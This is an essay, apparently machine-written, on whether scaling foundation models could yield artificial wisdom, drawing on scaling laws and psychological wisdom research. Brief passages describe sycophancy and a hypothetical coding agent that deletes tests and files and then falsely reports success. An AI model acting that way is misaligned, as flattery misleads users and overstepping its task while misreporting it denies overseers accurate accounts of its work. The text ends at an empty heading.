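# Whether scaling foundation models can produce artificial wisdom

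## What the question asks

Artificial wisdom is wisdom, or behaviour that meets the standards for wisdom, in an artificial system. For years, AI developers have relied heavily on training larger models on more data with more computation. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether taking this approach far enough would also produce wisdom, partly because they mean different things by "scaling" and "wise".

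There is no longer much doubt that AI can solve hard problems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked it.

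Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, raises the possibility that AI's ability in mathematics and code does not reach far beyond them, so that a model could settle the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, state that AI systems are not wise. They think people need wisdom for problems that analysis cannot settle because the values at stake share no common scale, nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the situation lies far outside anyone's experience. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, was hard but had a precise statement and a mechanical test for success. In the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems*, Johnson compares AI to a child genius who still needs wisdom from its human parents. The judgment that AI is not wise rests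 on the models of 2024 and early 2025, and some of the failings behind it may have faded since, but the two sorts of problem still differ. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024) open an essay on generative AI with a riddle about something "interactive and wise, yet not alive", and add that such entities have recently appeared among us. The riddle is hardly an argument, but it shows that some scholars are willing to use the word "wise" for AI.

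### What developers scale

According to *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (2022), researchers at Stanford coined the term "foundation models" for large models that developers use as a base and adapt to particular tasks. Most of the debate about wisdom concerns one kind of foundation model, the large language models behind chatbots.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In post-training, developers shape how the resulting model answers and acts. In the classic version, described in an article in Communications of the ACM, people score many of the model's responses, and a second network learns to predict those scores. Developers then use the predicted scores to push the model towards answers that people like. Many also use reinforcement learning on tasks, in which the model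 makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

Scaling means increasing a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), its training data or its training computation while leaving the method alone. Its effect on pretraining is remarkably regular. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, described how prediction error falls as a power of each quantity. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained models of 70 million to more than 10 billion parameters on varying amounts of text and fitted the results with a formula that has become standard:

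$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. The more probability the model gave to the token that came next, the lower the loss. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The remaining letters are constants estimated from the training runs. A and α determine how much error comes from the model's finite size and how fast that error shrinks as the model grows, and B and β do the same for the finite amount of training data. Both terms approach zero slowly as N and D grow. If α were one third, halving the size term would take eight times as many parameters.

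Scaling does not change E, which Hoffmann and colleagues interpret as the entropy of natural text. This is the loss of an ideal process that knew the exact probability of every continuation. Even that process would often be wrong about the next word, because nobody can foresee which of many possible continuations a writer will pick. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which fits the same formula to a different family of language models, describes E as a lower bound that no model can attain. On this formula, then, scaling pretraining can at most give a model perfect knowledge of how text tends to continue. No term in the formula bears on whether a model with that knowledge would give good counsel.

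A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a gain in every ability, because loss is an average over all text and can improve while some parts get worse. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their formula by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same amount of computation as had been used for the older Gopher, which had four times the parameters and far less training data. Chinchilla predicted text better and averaged 67.6% on an exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It did worse on four subjects, including moral scenarios, though that single exam result from 2022 is too little to support any conclusion about morals.

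### Emergence and asymptote

Someone who expects wisdom to come with scale may expect it to appear suddenly or expect models to approach it gradually. If it appeared suddenly, wisdom would be an emergent ability. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) quotes the usual definition, by Wei and colleagues, of an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller models. Performance typically stays near chance up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above chance. If models approached it gradually, wisdom would be an asymptotic property, which a system approaches ever more closely as its scale grows without limit, perhaps without fully attaining it at any finite size. The textbook example is the loss approaching E.

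An ability can emerge suddenly with scale without approaching wisdom, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose researchers scored advice from 0 to 100 and a wise person scored 90. Models might score near zero for years, then jump to 60 and stay there, which would show that an ability had emerged but fallen short of wisdom. Their scores might instead rise towards 90 in smaller and smaller steps, or rise gradually and level off at 70. Wisdom is an asymptotic property of scaling only if the scores tend to 90, and for a long stretch that curve could look just like the one that levels off at 70.

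Shu and colleagues deliberately combine the two ideas. They define a performance function of data size, model size and training steps, and hold that intelligence emerges only if the function has a limit as all three go to infinity. Scaling laws then describe how quickly a model approaches that limit. They prove what conditions a network's repeated building blocks must meet for the limit to exist, and conclude that designs like GPT-2 meet them but designs like GPT-1 do not. However, the existence of a limit does little to show whether a model can become wise, because the function measures how well a model generalises, and a model could converge on something short of wisdom.

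Claims that scaling will produce wisdom are also hard to test. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish a weak hypothesis, that error falls as a power of computation, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly appear as error falls. They argue that evidence could refute the weak hypothesis but not the strong one, because the strong one doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. A claim about wisdom names the ability but not when it will appear. If the claim is about what scaling can produce in the limit, no number of disappointing models can refute it, since the next one might be better. Results also depend on the measure used. Shu and colleagues cite work in which sudden jumps in ability mostly vanish when researchers replace an all-or-nothing score, such as accuracy, with one that gives partial credit. If the scoring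 rule can affect whether an ability seems to emerge in arithmetic, it can surely do so in tests of wisdom, such as giving advice about a family quarrel.

### Three readings of the claim

"Scaling yields wisdom" could be a claim about pretraining alone, about larger models under today's post-training, or about more computation of every kind.

The formula directly covers the pretraining reading, which is the hardest to defend. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects even the weaker idea that scale leads from predicting language to cognition. It argues that scale brings "coverage and interpolation, not epistemic access". In its view, a bigger model is trained on more text and fills the gaps more smoothly, but gains no access to what the text is about. The Riemann proof is some evidence against any such view of finished systems, but it gives little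 support to the pretraining reading, because Claude had a great deal of further training.

Post-training brings in human judgement, along with its weaknesses. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, points to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or good advice. Human raters often reward agreement, and Chang notes that the problem has persisted through several generations of far more capable models. If raters like flattery, a larger model trained on their scores may flatter more skilfully. Better raters might prevent that, but the improvement would then come from the raters rather than from scale.

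The widest reading of "scaling" also includes reinforcement learning and anything else developers can use computation for. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check success, as Lean can check a proof, but no such program exists for good advice. Johnson and colleagues observe that AI training typically grades a model's outputs and not its reasoning, so a model can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. A defender of scaling could suggest rewarding outcomes instead, such as whether two brothers reconciled or a patient recovered. These would be a poor training signal, though perhaps not a useless one, because they take years to arrive and depend heavily on luck.

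The widest reading also makes it hard to separate scaling from design. If a developer designs exercises that teach a model to admit ignorance and then runs them at great scale, some of the gain comes from computation and some from the design. Only the gain from computation counts as scaling in the sense defined above. The distinction matters because many critics of scaling do not object to artificial wisdom itself. Johnson and colleagues suspect that wise AI may need changes to training, prompting and architecture. Chang writes that wisdom "must be installed, not deduced". If they are right, the scaling claim would be false, but people may well still build wise machines.

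### An answer, an adviser, an agent

To call an answer wise is to judge a piece of text, whoever or whatever produced it. A proverb on a calendar can qualify.

An adviser has to do better than that, and do so repeatedly for particular people. It must ask for the facts they left out, and recognize when its usual advice does not fit or when someone else knows more. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows the patient's history. The person advised still makes the decision and can reject bad advice.

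An agent acts on its judgement without a person checking it first. Chang imagines a coding agent told only to clean up a software repository. It deletes the tests and some inconvenient files, rewrites the documentation, and reports success. Each step may have been competent, but the agent failed to recognise what it should have left alone. Autonomous wisdom is an agent's good judgement in action, with no person supplying or correcting it. The Riemann proof was not unaided work, even within mathematics. According to the Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, many mathematicians see it as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines find together what neither could find alone.

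The literature on artificial wisdom has mostly aimed at systems that advise people. The phrase was in academic use by 2013. Jeste, Graham and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked in psychiatry, specified it in detail in *Beyond artificial intelligence*, modelling their specification on studies of wise people. In their account, a wise system would learn from experience, correct itself and draw on several perspectives. It would behave with empathy and compassion, model good social decisions, recognise users' emotions, and help users manage those emotions and decide well. Their table of components lists pro-social behaviour, self-reflection, emotional regulation, acceptance of diverse perspectives, decisiveness and social advising. They concede in a footnote that a computer would have no emotions of its own to regulate and could only help users regulate theirs.

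Jeste and colleagues also proposed a test modeled on Alan Turing's. An evaluator questions a person and a machine by text only, using moral dilemmas such as the trolley problem, and the machine passes if the evaluator cannot reliably tell them apart. The test assesses only answers, and it does not require the person to be wise, so a machine could pass by giving answers as muddled as an ordinary person's. Famous dilemmas are also poor test material because discussions of them already appear in the training data, a problem Johnson and colleagues warn about with tasks from the psychology literature.

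Jeste and colleagues write that only humans can truly be wise, because only humans have consciousness, autonomy, will and theory of mind (the capacity to attribute beliefs and wishes to others), and that computers can at most perform wise acts. They present the premise as generally agreed and do not argue for it. They were also writing in 2020, about AI that they described as narrow. If the premise holds, no amount of scaling would make a foundation model truly wise.

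The dispute over autonomous wisdom is about the agent, and chiefly about larger models given the post-training that developers already use. A model with only pretraining continues text, and hardly anyone proposes putting one in charge of anything. Defenders can fall back on the widest reading of the question, under which more reinforcement learning might supply whatever today's training leaves out. A sceptic who wants to show that scaling cannot reach autonomous wisdom has to rule out that possibility too. Showing that a chatbot gives wise answers does not establish the defender's case.

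### Who makes the claim

The best-known endorsements of scaling, and the best-known doubts about it, concern intelligence. *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* traces the scaling hypothesis to Gwern Branwen in 2020 and Richard Sutton in 2019, and treats it as a view about how to reach general AI. In Fortune (2025), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the idea, quotes a 2022 remark about general intelligence by Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun as denying that scaling language models will by itself produce human-level AI.

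Chang comes closest to stating the claim for wisdom, but only to reject it. Chang describes an "intelligence-completeness thesis", the view that wisdom is just what a sufficiently intelligent system does, given more computation and better data. On this view, a clever enough agent looks further ahead, considers who is affected and avoids irreversible losses, because these affect whether it achieves its goals. Chang attributes the thesis to no particular author, but grants that it has a real intuition behind it, since smarter systems do on average handle such things better.

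*The Second Scaling Law*, a self-archived paper, explicitly denies that scaling can produce wisdom. Its subtitle holds that intelligence scales with parameters and wisdom with architecture. It reports a proof that the two are "asymptotically decorrelated", and experiments on three language models in which higher intelligence went with lower wisdom. The experimental evidence is weak, because the correlation is −0.39 across twelve data points, which could easily be chance. Two of the three models also belong to the same family, so the experiments can scarcely separate the effect of architecture from that of size. The paper defines wisdom as the capacity to learn from sequential experience and apply the lessons to new situations. This definition covers part of self-reflection but omits compassion, both of which are among the six components of wisdom that Jeste and colleagues list.

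## Studies of people: the components of wisdom and their relation to intelligence

Psychologists also disagree about whether compassion is part of wisdom. They began to study wisdom seriously around 1980. There is no agreed list of wise people to check a definition against, so each research group has tended to build its own definition and test. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) compares researchers to the blind men in an Indian story, who each touch one part of an elephant and then describe different animals. The disagreement matters for AI because a system could plausibly learn some of the proposed components from text, but others seem to require a life or a character.

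### What the accounts include

Paul Baltes and his group in Berlin ran the first large research programme on wisdom. They gave people short descriptions of life problems, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away, and asked them to think aloud. In the Berlin model, wisdom is expert knowledge about the important and difficult matters of life. Raters judge an answer by five criteria: whether the speaker knows relevant facts, for instance about adolescence; knows how to give advice; considers the girl's circumstances; accepts that other people hold different values; and allows for what nobody can foresee.

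Igor Grossmann and colleagues focus on how people reason through a conflict more than on how much they know. In their wise-reasoning approach, they look for intellectual humility, attention to other people's perspectives, recognition that situations change, and a search for compromise. Robert Sternberg's balance theory focuses on the solution. A wise solution weighs a person's own interests against those of their family and community, over both the short and the long term. It may involve adapting to the situation, changing it or leaving it. It must also aim at a common good, which for Sternberg separates wisdom from mere practical intelligence.

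Other researchers see wisdom as part of a person's character. Monika Ardelt's three-dimensional model combines a desire to understand life, a habit of looking at events from many sides, and compassion. The MORE model describes how people become wise and lists the resources that help them learn from hard experiences: an ability to manage uncertainty, openness, reflectiveness, and skill in recognising and regulating emotions.

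Whether AI could be wise depends heavily on which of these accounts is right. Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2023) point out in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* that on the cognitive accounts, wisdom can exist outside a person, in a religious text or in someone's answer to a dilemma. A chatbot's answer could then be wise in the same sense. Ardelt holds that knowledge stays theoretical until a person has experienced its truth and changed as a result. Glück and Weststrate place developmental accounts such as MORE between these positions, because they allow people who want to grow to learn from what happened to others. A language model has only read about experiences such as marriage, so more text could help it a great deal on the Berlin account but not at all on Ardelt's.

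In 2019 researchers formed a task force to find common ground. Their common wisdom model defines wisdom as morally grounded reasoning and problem-solving in matters that can affect other people. The reasoning includes weighing several viewpoints, reflecting, fitting the solution to the context, and recognising the limits of one's knowledge. The moral grounding is the desire to balance one's own interests with those of others, pursue the truth, and acknowledge a shared humanity. Dong and colleagues call this consensus only a beginning.

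In an expert survey that Glück and Weststrate cite, wisdom researchers rated the importance of 53 items on a scale from 1 to 9. Recognising the limits of one's own knowledge averaged 8.8, self-reflection 8.6, rich knowledge of life 8.4 and empathy 8.3. Altruism, between 7 and 8, and humility as a general trait, at 7.7, were rated somewhat lower but still high.

### Managing problems that analysis cannot settle

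Johnson and colleagues see wisdom as a way of handling problems that analysis cannot settle, which they call intractable. In their theory, people manage these problems with object-level strategies, which produce possible solutions, and metacognitive strategies, which regulate the object-level ones. For example, a metacognitive strategy can determine which object-level strategy to trust in a given case.

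One of their examples is Willa, whose children are arguing bitterly about money. She draws on her experience to explain why they should compromise for now and put their relationship as siblings first. Her object-level strategy may be a rule of thumb, such as "prioritise family relationships". She could instead have used a story about how similar quarrels ended, or a formal calculation of who owes what. Such strategies often conflict. For example, the proverbs "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" cannot both be good advice on the same occasion.

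Metacognition therefore has to obtain the information that a strategy needs, choose between conflicting strategies, and check whether the result makes sense. Willa might need to find out how the quarrel began and decide whether peace matters more than fairness here. Johnson and colleagues add that she would question her usual advice if one child were taking advantage of the other. Her rule of thumb is easy to state, and it will appear many times in a language model's training data. It is harder to notice that the rule does not fit this family. Johnson and colleagues think AI is currently weakest at this kind of metacognition.

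They acknowledge that metacognition is not the whole of wisdom, since most accounts also treat concern for others and the common good as central. But they suggest the two may be connected, because putting the common good first may often be the best policity even for a selfish person who deals with the same partners repeatedly or whose reputation is at stake. This gives some support to the idea that a clever enough agent would act wisely without caring about anyone, but only where behaving badly would have bad consequences for the agent. An agent that could cheat a stranger once, unobserved, would have no such reason to hold back.

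### How psychologists measure wisdom

Psychologists measure wisdom in two main ways. In performance measures, such as the Berlin problems, people respond to a dilemma and trained raters score what they say. In self-report measures, people rate statements about themselves. The San Diego Wisdom Scale (SD-WISE) is a 24-item self-report questionnaire. Its six subscales cover the same six components that Jeste and colleagues listed in their specification of artificial wisdom, including pro-social behaviour, emotional regulation and decisiveness.

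Self-reports of wisdom are easy to collect, but wise people should be more aware of their own faults and so may rate themselves lower than unwise people do. In *How to measure wisdom*, which compared several measures in the same people, self-report scores fell largely in the upper half of their scales and Berlin scores largely in the lower half. The scales are not directly comparable, but the contrast is consistent with people overrating themselves. A questionnaire's structure can also fail to replicate in a new population. In *Exploring the Wisdom Structure*, a study of 624 people in Spain, Ardelt's scale did not reproduce its original three dimensions, and the researchers had to select a new, shorter set of items.

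Performance measures avoid self-flattery, but they test what people say about someone else's problem. Glück and Weststrate note that people reason more wisely about a problem when they imagine it is someone else's, so a good score may not predict what a person would do in their own crisis. Sternberg (2022), in *The Intelligent Attitude*, adds that the tasks usually lack the high stakes and emotional weight of real problems, and that scoring can be subjective. He also notes that complex tasks take so long that researchers can seldom use enough of them for a reliable score.

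If all these instruments measured the same thing, people who scored high on one would score high on the others. Glück and Weststrate collected published correlations for ten pairs of wisdom measures and found values from .19 to .58, most of them below .40. A correlation (r) is 0 when two scores have no linear relation and 1 when they rise together perfectly, and its square is the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for. At .30, one measure accounts for only 9% of the variation in another.

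Glück and Weststrate think that measures of wisdom differ more than the theories behind them. In a study they describe, participants completed four wisdom measures and were interviewed about a serious conflict and another difficult event in their own lives. The four measures mostly correlated below .30. But when raters scored the interview transcripts by the criteria of four different theories, the scores correlated at about .70 to .80. They also correlated above .60 with the impressions of untrained students, who used their own ideas of wisdom. This is fairly good evidence that the theories describe related qualities, but thoughtful, well-told stories may have made such a good general impression that raters marked them up on every criterion. Raters could do the same with fluent answers from a chatbot.

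The choice of wisdom measure matters most for concern for others. Glück and Weststrate report that a questionnaire on empathic concern correlated at .26 with Ardelt's scale and at .39 with another self-report scale. Its correlation with performance on the Berlin problems was −.01, so people who said they felt for others gave neither better nor worse answers. Psychologists who had only the questionnaires would think that a wise adviser has to care about others, but the Berlin problems give little reason to think so.

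### Wisdom and intelligence

Wisdom and intelligence are related, but not closely. *How Wisdom Emerges from Intellectual Development* puts the correlation at about .3, where intelligence includes processing speed, reasoning and vocabulary, and wisdom includes such things as integrating several points of view and ethical considerations. Results vary a good deal between studies. Dong and colleagues gathered 16 articles and unpublished projects, and note that many found no significant correlation and few found a negative one.

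Where wisdom correlates with intelligence, the correlation tends to be larger for crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge and vocabulary) than for fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). Dong and colleagues also expected intelligence to matter more for rated answers than for self-reports, because a hard dilemma calls for a person's best thinking. Their summary lists openness and well-being, but not intelligence, as correlates that both kinds of measure share.

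In *A route to well-being* (2013), Grossmann's group compared how wise reasoning and intelligence relate to well-being in a random sample of Americans. People who reasoned more wisely about social conflicts were more satisfied with life, had better relationships, brooded less and lived longer. The link remained when the researchers controlled for socio-economic factors, verbal ability and several personality traits. Intelligence had no association with well-being.

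This is some of the best evidence that wise reasoning is more than intelligence. But it is a correlation, and well-being could improve reasoning rather than the reverse, since Glück and Weststrate report that people reason more wisely when they are in a better mood. The result also depends on the measure. *Looking Beyond Linear* cites a study that found zero correlations between well-being and the Bremen measure, an interview that tests how wisely people think about themselves.

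Experiments that change how wisely the same person reasons avoid some of these problems. Americans reason more wisely about US politics when they take the viewpoint of someone in Iceland. Their intelligence and knowledge do not change in the minutes it takes to read the instruction, so something else must have been limiting their reasoning. Training provides similar but weaker evidence. *A Self-Compassion and Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Mobile Intervention (Serene)* (Al-Refae, Al-Refae and colleagues, 2021) analysed 165 people, some of whom used a meditation app for four weeks while the rest waited to use it. The app's users ended up about a third of a standard deviation ahead in decisiveness and slightly less than that in emotional regulation. They had probably not become more intelligent, but they knew which group they were in and rated themselves, so the gains may partly reflect what they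 hoped would happen.

Most researchers conclude that intelligence is necessary for wisdom but not sufficient. Glück and Weststrate call intelligence a threshold variable, meaning that people probably need a certain amount to act wisely, but more beyond that point is unlikely to make them wiser. Sternberg argues that intelligence is not sufficient because wisdom depends on attitudes as well as abilities. Wise people must be able to balance interests and find a common good, and they must also want to. Some people who have the ability "simply decide not to". He thinks that intelligence itself also involves attitudes, such as caring whether one's information is true. If so, a low correlation between IQ and wisdom is partly due to IQ tests not measuring these attitudes.

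However, a correlation is a poor test of the threshold idea. If intelligence were necessary but not sufficient for wisdom, researchers should find clever people at every level of wisdom and hardly any wise people of very low intelligence. A correlation of .3 fits both that pattern and a weak, steady effect across the whole range of intelligence. The difference matters for scaling because more intelligence would add nothing to wisdom above a threshold, whereas a very large increase could add a lot if the effect is weak but steady.

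### Does concern add to knowledge or multiply it?

Glück and Weststrate tried to combine partial accounts of wisdom into one integrative model. Its three cognitive components are knowledge of life and of oneself, metacognitive capacities, and self-reflection. Its three noncognitive components are an exploratory orientation (curiosity and open-mindedness), concern for others, and emotion regulation. The model's central claim is that in a difficult situation, the noncognitive components moderate the effect of the cognitive ones, determining how much a person's knowledge affects what they do.

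A hard problem, such as a fight with one's partner, stirs up emotions and motives. Someone who is habitually curious, caring and good at handling emotions stays open and calm and can use what they know, while someone who becomes angry or thinks only of winning doesn't use the same knowledge. This would explain why an excellent psychotherapist can have a private life in disarray, and why a person's wisdom varies much more than their knowledge from one situation to the next.

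An invented example shows why it matters whether the components add or multiply. Suppose a system scores 0.5 for knowledge and 0.3 for concern, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Its wisdom score is 0.4 if wisdom is the average of the two, and 0.15 if it is their product. If scaling then raises knowledge to 1 but leaves concern unchanged, the average rises to 0.65. The product doubles, but only to 0.3, and it cannot rise further unless concern does.

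Moderation does not have to be as strict as a product. Statisticians usually write it like this:

$$W = b_1K + b_2C + b_3KC$$

W is wisdom, and the three b's are weights that researchers would have to estimate from data. Concern moderates knowledge whenever b₃ is not zero, because an extra unit of knowledge adds b₁ + b₃C to wisdom. The pure product is the special case in which b₃ is 1 and the other weights are 0. If b₁ and b₃ are both 0.5 and b₂ is 0, concern still moderates knowledge, but a system with K = 1 and C = 0.3 scores 0.65, the same as under the average. How much knowledge alone can raise a system's wisdom therefore depends mainly on b₁.

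Glück and Weststrate seem to have something close to the product in mind, since they hold that neither group of components is enough without the other. They support this partly with a thought experiment about a person who knows a great deal about life but has little concern for others. They think no one would call this person wise, and most people would probably agree. This is evidence about how people use the word "wise", but it does not show that such a person would give bad advice.

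The common scoring method rests on the opposite assumption, that strength in one component makes up for weakness in another. Treichler, Palmer and colleagues (2022), in *Women and Men Differ in Relative Strengths in Wisdom Profiles*, gave SD-WISE to 659 adults. Women and men had the same average total, 3.86, but men scored higher on decisiveness and emotional regulation and women on the other four subscales. The totals match the plain averages of the subscales, so someone who scored 4.3 on five subscales and 1.9 on pro-social behaviour would get a total of 3.9, slightly above the sample average. Yet Treichler and colleagues call compassion the most important component of wisdom. If they are right, it is strange to score wisdom with a plain average, which gives every subscale equal weight.

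There is little direct evidence on how the components combine. In the closest experiment that Glück and Weststrate describe, participants thought about the nature of wisdom and were then asked to try to give a wise response to the Berlin problems. The instruction had no effect on average, but it helped people who were high in intelligence, life experience, and a personality factor combining self-regulation with openness to growth. People low in these qualities did worse than they would have under the standard instructions. We would expect this sort of pattern if the components multiply, although the experiment did not measure concern for others.

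Other parts of the model rest on even less evidence. Glück and Weststrate say that no study has tested whether knowledge of life is related to wisdom, because everyone takes it for granted. They also say that properly testing the model's predictions would require a good measure of wise behaviour, which doesn't exist yet. More concern may not always be better, either, and a simple product of K and C can't account for that. In one study, people who watched videos of advisers judged those who showed moderate empathy to be the wisest. Glück and Weststrate suggest that sharing another person's feelings too fully can make it harder to see the wider picture.

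### From people to machines

The weak correlation between intelligence and wisdom in people does not imply that scaling could make AI far more intelligent without making it wiser, though that may be true.

Correlations depend on who is in the sample. Eyesight matters for driving, but among licensed drivers it may have little to do with accidents, because nearly all of them see well enough to drive. Studies of wisdom likewise compare people with one another, and people differ much less than a small language model differs from a large one. Glück and Weststrate are generalising from the human range when they say that intelligence beyond a threshold is unlikely to add wisdom, since nobody has tested a person with several times the ability of the cleverest participant.

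Noisy measurement also makes correlations look smaller than they are. In an invented example, if real differences between people account for half the variation in wisdom scores and 80% of the variation in intelligence scores, a true correlation of .47 would show up as about .30. The correlation of about .3 between wisdom and intelligence is also roughly as high as many of the correlations between different wisdom measures. If it proved that wisdom and intelligence are separate things, the same reasoning would show that the Berlin problems and Ardelt's scale measure separate things.

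The most important difference between people and language models is what produces their scores. Whatever makes one person better than another at intelligence tests doesn't necessarily teach them anything about family quarrels. Pretraining on more text exposes a language model to both mathematics and family quarrels, so its problem-solving and its knowledge of life could improve together much more closely than they do in people. Post-training could have the opposite effect. A developer who rewards a model only for correct proofs and working code might produce a wider gap between cleverness and judgement than exists in any human being. Almost all the people in these studies grew up among others who expected them to show some consideration, and a model's training may not include an equivalent.

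The integrative model does not carry over to machines unchanged. People need emotion regulation because anger and fear interfere with their use of what they know. A language model advising a stranger about a divorce has no personal stake in it and may have no anger or fear, so it could use its knowledge without needing to regulate emotions. Glück and Weststrate hold that concern, openness and emotion regulation matter more the more personally involved someone is, and matter least when people discuss an invented person's problem in a study. This suggests that a knowledgeable but uncaring system would do best at answering questions about dilemmas and advising strangers. Its lack of concern would matter more once it acted to protect its own goals.

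Concern also gives a person a reason to look for a solution that is good for everyone involved, and calm cannot replace that. A system might have a substitute for concern, such as a trained disposition to weigh everyone's interests, whether or not it felt anything. In the example with K and C, the question would then be whether C stays at 0.3 as a model grows. Studies of people cannot answer that, because people are not scaled up as models are.

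## Studies of people: whether wisdom is social

Most tests of wisdom examine one person at a time. Outside the laboratory, people tend to talk to someone before making a hard decision. If wisdom is social, these tests miss part of it, and a machine that judges by itself might lack that part.

"Wisdom is social" can mean three things. The learning claim is that people become wise through other people, for example through upbringing or quarrels. The exercise claim is that people judge more wisely with others, or with others' views in mind, than by themselves. The constitutive claim is that relations with other people are part of wisdom itself, not just a help to it, so someone without them would lack part of wisdom. If only the first two claims are true, wisdom is like playing the violin, which someone learns from teachers and may do better in a quartet but can still do alone. If the constitutive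 claim is true, wisdom is more like being a friend, which requires another person however kind and loyal someone is.

Only the constitutive claim would rule out a wise machine acting alone. If the learning claim is true, a machine could learn from people, perhaps from their writing, and then act by itself. If the exercise claim is also true, a machine acting alone would be at a disadvantage but might compensate in other ways.

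### Learning from others

A comparison of Japan and the United States gives some support to the learning claim. *Aging and Wisdom* (Grossmann, Karasawa and Izumi, 2012) reports interviews with random samples of 225 people in Michigan and 186 in the Tokyo area, aged 25 to 75. Participants read newspaper articles about conflicts between groups, such as a dispute among islanders over whether to let foreign companies drill for oil. They also read real letters to an advice columnist about siblings, friends and spouses. They predicted what would happen next and explained why, and trained coders scored their answers for wise reasoning.

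Older Americans reasoned more wisely than younger ones. The correlation between age and wise reasoning was .53 for conflicts between groups and .24 for personal conflicts. In Japan both correlations were close to zero (−.01 and −.06). Younger and middle-aged Japanese scored higher than Americans of the same age on both kinds of conflict. Among older people, the Americans scored higher on conflicts between groups, while the Japanese still scored higher on personal ones, but by a smaller margin. Fluid intelligence can't explain the American pattern, because it fell with age in both countries.

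Grossmann and colleagues suggest that a Japanese upbringing teaches people early how to keep relationships harmonious, while Americans have more open conflicts and keep learning from them. That is plausible, but they did not measure how many conflicts anyone had lived through. They also compared people of different ages at a single time, so the older Americans may belong to a generation that always reasoned more wisely. If their explanation is right, a society can pass on wise reasoning without every member needing decades of conflict to learn it. That would mildly support the idea that a machine could learn it second-hand, although the young Japanese learned it by growing up among people, not just by reading.

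Research on children also supports the learning claim. Staudinger and Joos (2000), in *Interactive Minds*, review studies in which children worked on problems with another child or an adult. The children improved only afterwards, when they worked alone, so they had evidently learned something they could use without the partner.

### Thinking with others

In 1996, Ursula Staudinger and Paul Baltes found something similar in adults, in an experiment that Staudinger and Joos describe. They recruited 122 pairs of people aged 20 to 70 who already knew each other. The participants thought aloud about Berlin-style problems, such as a phone call from a friend who has decided to commit suicide, and raters scored the answers by the Berlin criteria. Everyone answered individually, but what they did beforehand varied.

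| What people did before answering | Score compared with answering at once |
|---|---|
| Thought alone for 10 minutes | Little or no higher |
| Talked with their partner for 10 minutes | No higher |
| Talked with their partner for 10 minutes, then thought alone for 5 | One standard deviation higher |
| Spent 10 minutes imagining what people whose advice they valued would say | One standard deviation higher |

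A gain of one standard deviation is large. If the scores follow a bell curve, it moves an average performer above about 84% of the people who answered immediately. Conversation alone did not help. Staudinger and Joos attribute this to participants having no time to think about what their partner had said.

The most informative comparison is between the people who imagined other people's advice and those who thought alone, because both groups had ten minutes and nobody to talk to. Those who imagined advice did clearly better. This is good evidence for the exercise claim if "with others" includes having their views in mind, and it suggests that the others need not be present. A defender of the constitutive claim could reply that the participants drew on real people they had known, but that makes the relationships a source of wisdom, which is the learning claim.

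### Solomon's paradox

In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) named the tendency to reason more wisely about other people's social problems than about one's own after the Biblical king, who was famous for judging others' disputes but managed his own affairs badly. In their first experiment, 104 students in romantic relationships imagined that either their own partner or their best friend's partner had confessed to sleeping with a close friend. They then rated, among other things, how important it was to look for a compromise and to know more about the circumstances, and listed ways events might turn out. Students who thought about their friend's relationship scored about one standard deviation higher than those who thought about their own.

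The second experiment, with 120 students, tested a remedy called self-distancing. Some students thought about their own betrayal in the first person. Others used their own name and "he" or "she", as if the betrayal had happened to somebody else. The students who distanced themselves scored about as high as those thinking about a friend.

A third experiment repeated the test with 469 American adults and a different kind of betrayal. People aged 60 to 80 showed the same paradox as people aged 20 to 40. Self-distancing again narrowed the gap, but the remaining gap was close to statistical significance. Grossmann and Kross combined the second and third experiments and estimated the gap remaining after distancing at 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.98 to 1.28. They conclude that distancing eliminates the gap, but an interval that wide is also compatible with a large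 one.

The scoring is also debatable, because it counts a readiness to compromise as wise, and a person who decides to leave an unfaithful partner may be judging well. Still, the basic effect appeared in all three experiments. It is hard to reconcile with the view that wisdom is knowledge, because people reason less wisely about their own relationships than about their friends', even though they know much more about their own.

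The paradox helps explain why asking a friend for advice is useful, since the friend already has distance from the problem. But people can get at least some of that distance on their own by thinking about the problem in the third person. Other people therefore seem to be one way to see a problem more clearly, and the experiments give no reason to think that seeing it clearly has to involve them.

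### Situations and institutions

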